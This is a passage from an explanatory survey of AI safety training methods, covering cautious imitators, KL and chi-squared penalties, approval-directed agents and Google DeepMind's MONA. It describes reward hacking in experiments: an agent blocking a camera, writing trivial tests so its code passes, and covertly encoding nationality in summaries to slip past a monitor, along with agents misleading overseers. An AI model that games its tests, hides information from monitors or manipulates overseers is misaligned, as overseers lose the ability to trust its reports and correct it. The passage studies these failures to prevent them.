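As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that excludes any action it isn't sure the demonstrator would take. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by current weight, and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.

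Suppose a robot has three models of how cooks behave at an unfamiliar stove, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, it keeps the first two and drops the third, which would need a weight of at least 0.2.

| Method | First model | Second model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Microwave | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Oven | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blowtorch | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

An ordinary imitator would average its models' predictions and give the blowtorch a probability of at least 0.03. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its models assigns, so the blowtorch gets zero because the first model gives it zero. These lowest probabilities add up to only 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

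The guarantee holds only if the correct model of the demonstrator is among the imitator's candidate models. Let *w* be that model's initial weight and δ the acceptable risk of failure. If α is less than *δw*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct model always stays among the credible ones. In that case, the imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and will never do anything the demonstrator would never do.

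The guarantee is much weaker for things the demonstrator would do very rarely. By the earlier arithmetic, a budget of 10 nats still lets the agent do something about half the time even if the demonstrator would do it only once in a billion times. The remedy corrects the imitator's errors, but it doesn't make KL divergence a stricter measure.

Asking for help also limits the agent's capability. A designer who accepts a 1% risk and gives the correct model an initial weight of one in a million needs an α below 10⁻⁸. With a threshold this low, the imitator may keep many models, and they will often disagree. If every action has at least one credible model that rules it out, the agent can't act. An earlier result by Cohen and two colleagues gives some reassurance. The cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability must fall towards zero.

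Nobody can yet build this imitator, because the ideal version would have to weigh every possible program and no known method approximates it well enough with neural networks. Designers could train several networks and take the lowest of their predictions, but networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility.

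In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One reply was that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend past ideas of normal behaviour to it as well. The counterargument was that rewards can be extended further than ideas of normal behaviour, since somebody could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would take the intermediate steps. Cohen and colleagues accept some loss of this kind, and describe their aim as performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

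### Stricter measures of distance

Some alternatives to KL divergence are worse, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 lets an agent do something 1% of the time even if the base policy never does it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the agent's utility. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

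Chi-squared divergence, written χ², is stricter. It averages the ratio *π(a)/γ(a)* itself over the agent's choices, instead of its logarithm, and subtracts 1. An action that is a million times as likely as under the base policy therefore counts a million times, where KL divergence counts it as 14. The quantilizer with *q* = *e*⁻¹⁰ has a χ² divergence of at most about 22,000. Limits that just allow this quantilizer have very different effects on a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy:

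| Restriction | Highest probability the behaviour can reach |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 10 nats | 52% |
| χ² divergence of at most 22,000 | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = *e*⁻¹⁰ | 0.002% |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends using χ² and comparing how often the agent's policy and the base policy reach each state and take each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions the two policies take in the same state. In the paper's simulated treatment of diabetes, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step has a small divergence in actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, which comparing the states reveals. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single response from a language model, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

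Their theorem applies if the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation *r*, greater than zero, under the base policy. Measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Then

*true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]*

Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the proxy improves by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward improves by at least 1. If χ² is 25, the formula allows a loss of up to 1.25.

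Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, each with a base policy and a flawed proxy. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestricted agent raised it by blocking the ramps onto the highway. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No restriction | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
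| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both restrictions prevented the worst outcomes. KL on actions barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic simulator and did slightly worse than it in the glucose task. The stricter method improved on the base policy everywhere, though KL on states did better in the pandemic simulator, with a score of −10.24. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its best true reward, which designers normally can't observe. They also can't calculate the comparison of states exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to estimate it.

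Replacing KL divergence with χ² also leaves the problem of the imitator unsolved, because the penalty still uses the same imitator's probabilities and allows anything to which the imitator gives enough weight. But it could greatly increase the penalty for a sudden switch to maximising the reward. With Δ = 30 bits, the upper limit on the penalty is 21 nats in KL divergence and about a billion in χ².

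### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues found that an agent can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. An example is a proxy that mistakenly scores a response above *t* with probability 1/*t*².

An agent can then pick *t* = 1,000,000 and produce such responses once in 10,000 times instead of once in a trillion. This raises its average score by about 100 and moves it only 0.002 nats from the base policy. With *t* = 1,000,000,000 it gains the same 100 while moving less than 0.000003 nats. The rest of the time it copies the base policy, so people see almost no improvement in its work. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

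If the tail is light, extreme errors are too rare for this to work. With a probability of *e*^−*t*, for example, gaining 100 requires about 100 nats of divergence whichever *t* the agent picks. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, and the true value has a light tail but no upper limit, lowering the penalty weight λ can raise the true value as far as designers like. They add that errors and true value are probably related in practice. Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for picking only responses that score above a high threshold. Under some further conditions, the true value then falls back to that of the base policy as the threshold rises.

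The scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. A search also found strings of text with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the KL penalty would have been effective against this trick. Future reward models could have heavier tails, but developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward.

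### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base policy. That is no longer true of models trained to reason through long problems. Many of these learn by GRPO, a method that generates several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO originally included a KL penalty too, but in the training loss instead of the reward.

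*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty. Its developers argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty was unnecessary. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, which reduces the opportunity for reward hacking. Developers of other open models also dropped the penalty. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it let the model reach its full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports no over-optimisation.

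DAPO still limits how fast the model changes. Its training objective gives no extra credit for raising a token's probability more than 28% above its value under the model that generated the current batch of answers. This limit makes training steadier, but it applies afresh to each batch, so it doesn't keep the model near familiar behaviour. A token whose probability rose by 28% each time would become a billion times as likely after 84 batches.

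Other developers have kept the penalty and adjusted it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *fg-expo* (2026) proposes setting the strength according to the model's current accuracy, and says that recent work treats the penalty mainly as a way to stabilise training. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which trains image-generation models, a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking without lowering any of the final rewards.

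Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much depends on the reward. They trained small models on school mathematics problems and measured the share of correct answers:

| Reward | Model size (billions) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
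| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Another model as judge | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Another model as judge | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a reliable rule scored the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger one. When a judge that could make mistakes scored them, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than before. Models trained this way had learned to get better scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags. Developers who dropped the penalty for mathematics therefore had good reason to, but their results are weak evidence about tasks that only a fallible judge can score.

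The last column shows the researchers' own alternative, which uses no base policy. It penalises a policy if small changes to the model's parameters would change its reward sharply, because the researchers expect narrow peaks in the reward to be mistakes more often than broad ones. They acknowledge that a broad peak can also be a mistake, and that the method would then steer the model towards it.

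Some developers keep a KL penalty but change the base policy during training. Ackermann and colleagues tried replacing the base policy at regular intervals with the current version of the model. On a summarising task, this raised one small model's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. But they calculate that ten such replacements give the same ideal policy as keeping the original base policy and making the penalty one tenth as strong. The penalty also then measures distance from a recent version of the agent, whose behaviour may no longer resemble what any person demonstrated.

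## Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. Before it acts, such an agent estimates what rating its overseer, whom Christiano names Hugh, would give each available action if he thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an agent that a base policy keeps close to things people have already done, it may take an entirely new action, as long as Hugh would consider it a good one.

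In the easiest case Christiano considers, the agent has software that can answer questions in ordinary English. The agent uses it to predict how Hugh, the overseer, would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh need not rate the actions himself. A robot pushing a box towards a vase might predict a rating of 0.1 for another push and 0.9 for turning left. It would then turn left, even though nobody had mentioned vases and pushing would deliver the box sooner.

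### Only moves the overseer would recognise

An approval-directed agent plays the chess moves that its overseer, Hugh, thinks are good, whereas an agent that picks actions for their predicted outcomes should play moves that are actually good. Suppose giving up the queen would win the game in twelve moves, but Hugh would see only a lost queen, even after a few hours at the board. The outcome-directed agent gives up the queen, while the approval-directed agent predicts that Hugh would rate the sacrifice badly and plays something else. A weak approval-directed agent may not be able to tell which moves Hugh would like.

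Christiano accepts this loss of capability. The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both Hugh and the agent, so the weaker of the two limits what the agent can do. Hugh may still prefer using the agent to doing the work himself, since it takes none of his time and he can oversee many agents at once. The agent can also predict what he would say after more thought than he has time to give each decision.

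Hugh could also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate the agent's choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than its final move. He could understand each choice, and billions of them might together produce better chess than he plays.

Christiano later used the name "act-based agents" for this design and others, including agents that do what the user would tell them to do and agents that learn the user's short-term preferences. A chess player may want to castle now, keep a bishop, win the game and live a fulfilling life. Act-based agents work from the more immediate of these preferences and leave the user to judge whether castling will lead to a fulfilling life, so they have only as much foresight as the user.

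### Strengthening the overseer

Christiano's main remedy is to improve the overseer along with the agent. An unaided person starts by overseeing a weak agent. That agent then helps the person judge the actions of a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on. Christiano thinks it's fine if people need a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent makes in a few seconds.

His later essay *Abstract approval-direction* explains why this might be feasible. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh doesn't need to know where the diamond is, only what the agent knows. If the agent's evidence makes box A 70% likely to contain the diamond and Hugh has the same evidence, he rates A above B, and the agent chooses as well as one that looks for the diamond directly. But if the agent has noticed a scratch that indicates the right box and Hugh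 wouldn't know about it, he would rate the boxes equally and the agent's knowledge would go unused.

Sometimes nobody can explain why an action works, but similar actions have worked before. Hugh could rate such an action highly because of that record, and an agent that never used this kind of reasoning would be much less capable. However, his rating would then depend on past outcomes. If those outcomes only looked good, he would be approving of whatever made them look good, and rating actions in advance was supposed to avoid that danger.

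In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to save Christiano's idea without relying on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's programme for strengthening overseers, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work very well. He points out that an agent inventing futuristic nanotechnology may consider plans that the overseer can't understand, let alone rate. A commenter replied that the agent must have built its new concepts from simpler ones, and that designers could reward it for explanations the overseer can follow.

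Byrnes also doubts that people could supply enough ratings. He notes that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second. Even one plan a second for 16 hours a day comes to 21 million a year, and thinking about each of those for three hours would take more than 7,000 years. The agent therefore needs a learned model to stand in for the overseer, and nobody knows what will happen when the model and the overseer disagree.

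### The bridge

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. The agent then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for going round, so it crosses. Every rating Hugh would give is correct, but an agent that drives onto 100 such bridges has a 63% chance that at least one collapses.

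Hugh could instead give 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.995 for an unnecessary detour. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's expected rating is now about 0.995, so the agent takes the detour. For a 1% risk, this works only if Hugh deducts no more than about 0.01 for unnecessary caution.

Alternatively, Hugh could judge the agent by what it knew at the time, and rate crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Christiano suggests doing both. He adds that this is easier if Hugh understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

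### Careless overseers and mistaken predictions

Christiano argues that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers and hide the problem from them. But if the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, an approval-directed agent only does half-hearted work. Hugh will soon notice, unless he has approved of actions that conceal it. If the agent is smarter than he expected, it can't use all its intelligence.

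The bridge example shows that a bad rating method can be dangerous even if the agent isn't working against anyone. A superficial overseer may also do more harm than Christiano suggests. If Hugh rates proposals by how polished they look, the agent will choose the most polished one, and it may look polished because it hides a flaw.

Christiano also expects mistakes in predicting Hugh to be mostly harmless. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they won't approve of an action that kills them. He describes a huge crater of good enough interpretations of human preferences, with the right one inside it. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, so it will eventually reach the right interpretation.

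Yudkowsky objected that an agent might learn a general rule, for example that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of utility. If its version of the measure were slightly wrong, it might kill its users because the rule recommended it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that the question was how hard it would be for the agent to notice the mistake.

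Carey suggested that Christiano's argument seemed right for an agent that draws its actions from those people usually take, as a quantilizer does, but not for one that optimises. This is a serious problem for Christiano because his agent optimises by taking the action with the highest predicted rating. Its predictions could be accurate for nearly every action and still be badly wrong about the one it chooses.

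### Changing the design later

If designers give an agent the wrong goal, they may be unable to correct it, because the agent might never fix the mistake on its own. Christiano worries that they could also lock in a bad theory of decision-making or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. Building an approval-directed agent locks in much less. The agent will change its way of reasoning if Hugh would approve of the change. If he would rate shutting down highest, it shuts down, even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on.

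But Hugh can still make a permanent mistake by approving of something irreversible. He can also approve of a new overseer, and a commenter warned that this could be a manipulator who had talked him into it. To take over as overseer, a manipulator would have to persuade Hugh only once, rather than influence him at every decision.

Even long reflection could change the overseer. Christiano says that if he thought for a very long time, his priorities might shift, or he might become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He considers thinking for a few hours at a desk much safer. This risk limits how far he can make the overseer more capable by letting the imagined Hugh think for longer, as he had proposed.

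### Influencing later ratings

Suppose an agent could give Hugh a drug that made him rate every action 1 instead of his usual 0.7. An agent that maximises the sum of its ratings would gain 30 points over the next 100 actions by drugging him. An approval-directed agent considers how Hugh, not yet drugged, would rate the drugging. He would presumably give it 0, so the agent doesn't do it.

Byrnes takes this comparison from a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski and argues that people sometimes work in a similar way. Someone who admires an honest person wants that person's praise, but usually doesn't want to get it by lying. They can imagine what their hero would think of the lie, and this puts them off even if they are sure nobody would find out. Byrnes doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe AI. A commenter asked what would correct the agent if the imagined approval diverged from what is good.

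The protection is less clear when the agent has to learn from examples what approval means. Hugh can then enter a rating for any past action, and the agent predicts what he will enter. Christiano says that this agent makes no effort to manipulate Hugh, but that its predictions depend on what it expects to do. If it expects to talk Hugh into liking an action, it may predict a high rating and take the action for that reason. Christiano also warns that someone else could enter false ratings, which might affect the agent as soon as it expected them.

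### Actions that mislead the overseer

An agent that leaves Hugh's future judgement alone can still take advantage of mistakes in his present judgement. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* points out that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and that the two are especially likely to differ at the extremes. Hugh may give an action the highest rating because he misunderstands it and expects impossibly good results, or because it comes with an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In the most extreme case, just viewing the proposal could compromise Hugh's computer and give the agent control of the ratings. This is a leak, because the agent is doing what the design requires.

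Christiano doesn't consider the problem fatal. Because Hugh rates actions rather than outcomes, the agent can gain only by misleading him about an action, not by producing a bizarre outcome that happens to score well. AI systems about as capable as the agent could also help Hugh by looking for misunderstandings and raising the strongest objections, and he could moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Some attacks would do irreversible damage as soon as he saw them, so slightly weaker systems would have to check the rating process beforehand. The quality of the help is therefore very important, and Christiano says he would still prefer agents that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

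### One action or a whole sequence

A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh and show him every possible action, and said the computer would find a sequence of actions that brainwashed him into approving. One reply was that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. If he rates one action at a time, the search covers only single actions.

A robot can be much less likely to choose a bad option if it compares single actions instead of whole plans. Suppose the best sound option gets a rating of 0.9, while Hugh's ratings of bad options follow a bell curve around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bad option then beats the sound one only if its rating is more than six standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a billion. A robot that chooses one of ten actions at each of twenty steps compares 200 ratings, so its chance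 of ever choosing a bad action is at most about one in five million. If it compared all 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps instead, about 100 billion bad plans would beat the sound one.

Rating single actions also lets Hugh consider what the agent has already done. If an assistant keeps moving a meeting by 15 minutes, for example, Hugh can object at the third move. But he has to recognise the first step of a good plan without having approved the whole plan. He may also approve a series of steps that ends badly, because he can't see where the steps lead. The agent isn't searching for such a series, though, since it picks each step for that step's rating.

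The reply also noted that the brainwashing would come from the description Hugh sees, so carrying out the sequence might not have bad consequences. It might not do anything useful either. With a long enough search, even a simple program would find single actions that Hugh misjudges.

### Approving of the agent's thinking

Christiano's last defence is to make the agent approval-directed on the inside as well. An agent makes many internal decisions before it acts, such as which calculation to do next. It could make each of these decisions to maximise *V(a)*, Hugh's rating of the final action *a*. Or each internal decision *i* could have its own rating, *Vᵢ*, which reflects what Hugh would think of that step. Christiano prefers the second arrangement where possible.

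Suppose an office assistant wants approval to move a meeting to a time when two people have to collect their children. Under the first arrangement, it might look for a description that hides the clash, because Hugh would then rate the move highly. Under the second, it would first need a good rating for the step "look for a description that hides the clash". Hugh would presumably reject that step, so the assistant would not look for such a description.

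The program can't choose every internal step this way, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation. At some level it just carries out its next instruction. Christiano suggests that the process could end with routines weaker than the overseer, where misleading actions are a smaller and more familiar problem. A commenter objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Moving them may still help if Hugh judges small steps more reliably than finished proposals, but he has to be able to understand those steps.

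A neural network's internal steps don't come with descriptions for Hugh to rate. In 2014 Christiano thought designers probably couldn't get an approval-directed agent by searching through possible programs and testing only their behaviour. He later came to think ordinary training methods could probably produce one. According to the reply about single actions, internal approval isn't really relevant to AI built with such methods. The defence therefore has no obvious use in today's systems.

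### Turner's objection

In 2022 Alexander Turner, who had proposed the whitelist of allowed changes, argued that nobody should build an agent that aims to get high evaluations for its plans. In his example, designers want diamonds, so they build one part that proposes plans and an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the first part aims for high estimates, its ideal plan is one that fools the evaluator, whether or not the plan produces any diamonds, so the designers have to defend the evaluator against the agent they built.

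Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first child aims to do whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work. The cleverer he gets, the more ways he finds to satisfy his idea of her judgement without working. The second child values hard work itself. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he walks away because he predicts that he would otherwise be distracted later. He may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes, because they would lead him to work less.

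Turner thinks his argument rules out approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions. He thinks the problem should be manageable if the set is small. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find some that are seriously misleading. This limits the protection Hugh gets from rating one action at a time, because a single email can be as persuasive as a long plan. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent.

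He objects to what a finished agent aims for, and explicitly says he is not objecting to the use of evaluations as rewards during training. His objection therefore doesn't directly apply to *MONA*, a training method whose approval signal draws on Christiano's proposal.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a child with the right values would be safe, but asked how the mother would produce one. She might instead get a child who values challenges that require hard work, so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, designers who want diamonds might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the agent for it. The agent could then come to value pictures of diamonds, and would pursue them with all its ability.

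Shah therefore thought that both designs needed a reliable way to evaluate what the agent does, one while the agent is running and the other during training. He also saw an advantage in an agent that works from evaluations, because its designers don't have to decide in advance what they want. If they can't say whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the evaluator can favour plans that help them find out.

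Turner answered that values can be imperfect and still work. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. But an evaluator that greatly overrates even one of the plans an agent can find may be disastrous, because the agent will choose that plan. Shah replied that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors, and that wrong values are dangerous because the agent uses all its intelligence to pursue them.

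Turner and Shah didn't settle which design was more promising. Turner suspected that they mostly disagreed about difficulty. He thought it was far harder to get good results from an agent that aims for evaluations, while Shah saw a smaller difference. But both expected that training with evaluations from people and their AI helpers would mostly produce agents with direct goals, such as making diamonds, rather than agents that aim to be rated highly. Shah thought this made good oversight during training important whichever of them was right. Turner wanted researchers to spend less time on evaluators that can't be fooled, and more on how rewards change what goes on inside an agent.

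Shah came closer to agreement with another participant, who also favoured agents with direct goals. Both thought that letting people see why an agent had chosen a plan would help either design. An overseer who could see that an assistant chose its wording to hide a clash could reject the proposal without spotting the clash itself.

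## Training on approval one step at a time

Shah thought people needed good oversight during training, whatever kind of agent it produced. In 2025 he, Sebastian Farquhar and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way to use an overseer's approval for this. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a form of reinforcement learning in which an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for how useful the overseer expects it to be, but not for the rewards that come after it. Christiano's agent predicts its overseer's ratings while it works, whereas a MONA agent learns from ratings during training and then acts on what it has learned.

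### Two ways to credit an action

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of

*r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …*

Here *s₀* is the present state, *a₀* is the action the agent takes in it, *r* is the reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA drops every term after the first and adds the overseer's approval, *A*:

*r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀)*

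In one of the paper's experiments, a robot in a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so the task ends as soon as a camera detects a box falling in. But the robot can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. If delivering one box without blocking the camera takes 6 steps, the robot scores 0.94. If blocking the camera and delivering both takes 15 steps, it scores 1.85.

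Ordinary training credits the first push towards the camera with the rewards that follow, so the robot learns to make it. Under MONA, the same push earns −0.01 immediately, plus the overseer's forecast of the score still to come. An overseer who wants a single box in the hole might see that the push has made the job longer, with 9 steps still to go, and forecast 0.91, giving the push a total of 0.90. A step towards the honest delivery leaves 5 more steps and gets −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. The robot therefore learns the honest route, even if the overseer has never considered that the robot could block the camera.

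Farquhar and colleagues call the camera trick multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high score alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but not for single-step hacking.

The researchers think this is still progress. A long plan offers more ways to mislead an overseer than a single step does, and it can start by tampering with the sensors or by creating a situation so unfamiliar that nobody knows how to judge it. The researchers expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behaviour, which is less dangerous.

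### What the agent gains by controlling

A theorem in the paper shows which parts of the future an agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each action, state or reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. This incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

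In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Each state has its own reward, and the agent maximises all of these rewards, so it has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent maximises only its immediate reward and its approval, which both depend on the state that the action directly produces. It therefore has a control incentive only on that state and those two rewards.

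A MONA agent still gains by making the overseer think well of its current action, even by deception, because approval is one of those two rewards, but it gains nothing by making the overseer easier to deceive later.

The paper also proves that MONA can do better than imitation. If approval equals the total reward an expert would earn after the action, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert, and it is optimal if the expert is. However, these results concern the reward in the formula, which may be a flawed proxy. In the room with the camera, an overseer who perfectly forecast the highest possible score and approved actions on that basis would favour the push towards the camera, which can lead to 1.85 points. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action leads to what they want, not just forecast the score.

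### Tests and then code

In the first of two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but did not assess whether the ten together covered the problem. The agent then wrote code and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the code passed. The set-up imitates work such as research, where people may have to rely on an agent to help define success.

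The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times with each method. Both methods used the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the reward for the code towards the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The code passed all ten tests but couldn't sort anything. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It ended up with a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did much better on a separate set of tests that neither agent had written.

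The ordinary agent's tests may have been a warning sign before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests for this problem contained only single words or nothing at all, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Neither method rewarded broad tests. Ten copies of an easy test would have earned full marks for correctness under both. MONA only removed the incentive to make the code easier to write, so a model already in the habit of writing easy tests might well have kept it.

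The researchers also had to instruct the model to write like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

### Loans without nationality

In the second experiment, the same model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a monitor penalised summaries that revealed nationality. They made nationality predict the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

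The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. Its summaries conveyed nationality indirectly, in ways the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. The researchers ran each method five times.

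In another run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality only indirectly, so the penalty can't have taught it to hide the information. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The researchers also checked whether the hack took two steps by having an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so most of the hack was in the summary. Later the agent did much better than the copy, so it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than another model could. MONA prevented both versions of the hack because it gave the summary no credit for the decision.

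### How far ahead to look

In the camera-room experiment, the researchers could vary how many steps of later reward the agent considered before approval replaced the rest. With one step, the method is MONA, and with enough steps it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. They calculated approval from a policy that did the job as intended, and added random errors to imitate an imperfect overseer.

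The one-step agent didn't learn to block the camera. Agents that looked further ahead blocked it more often, but they also coped better with errors in the approval. Even when the errors were large, agents that looked some intermediate number of steps ahead performed well without hacking. Without approval, an agent had to look several steps ahead to do the job.

How far ahead the agent can safely look depends on how many steps the hack takes. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. But designers won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so they have to guess cautiously. Looking less far ahead also isn't always safer or less effective. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

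An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tried it. To rule this out, the researchers started MONA training with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and the network unlearned the trick. The approval in this experiment favoured the honest route, unlike the test scores in the coding experiment.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to competing, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

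### Approval that depends on outcomes

Overseers could make better forecasts if they saw what happened next, but this can bring the hacking back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval score for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy, despite being trained with MONA.

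The approval depended on the copy's decision, which depended on the summary, so the agent gained by influencing the decision. The variant adds an arrow from a later state to the approval, and the theorem's proof works only because the diagram for MONA has no such arrow.

*MONA* lists six ways to determine approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
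|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can take only steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent can't use steps whose value the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a hack and not mention it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
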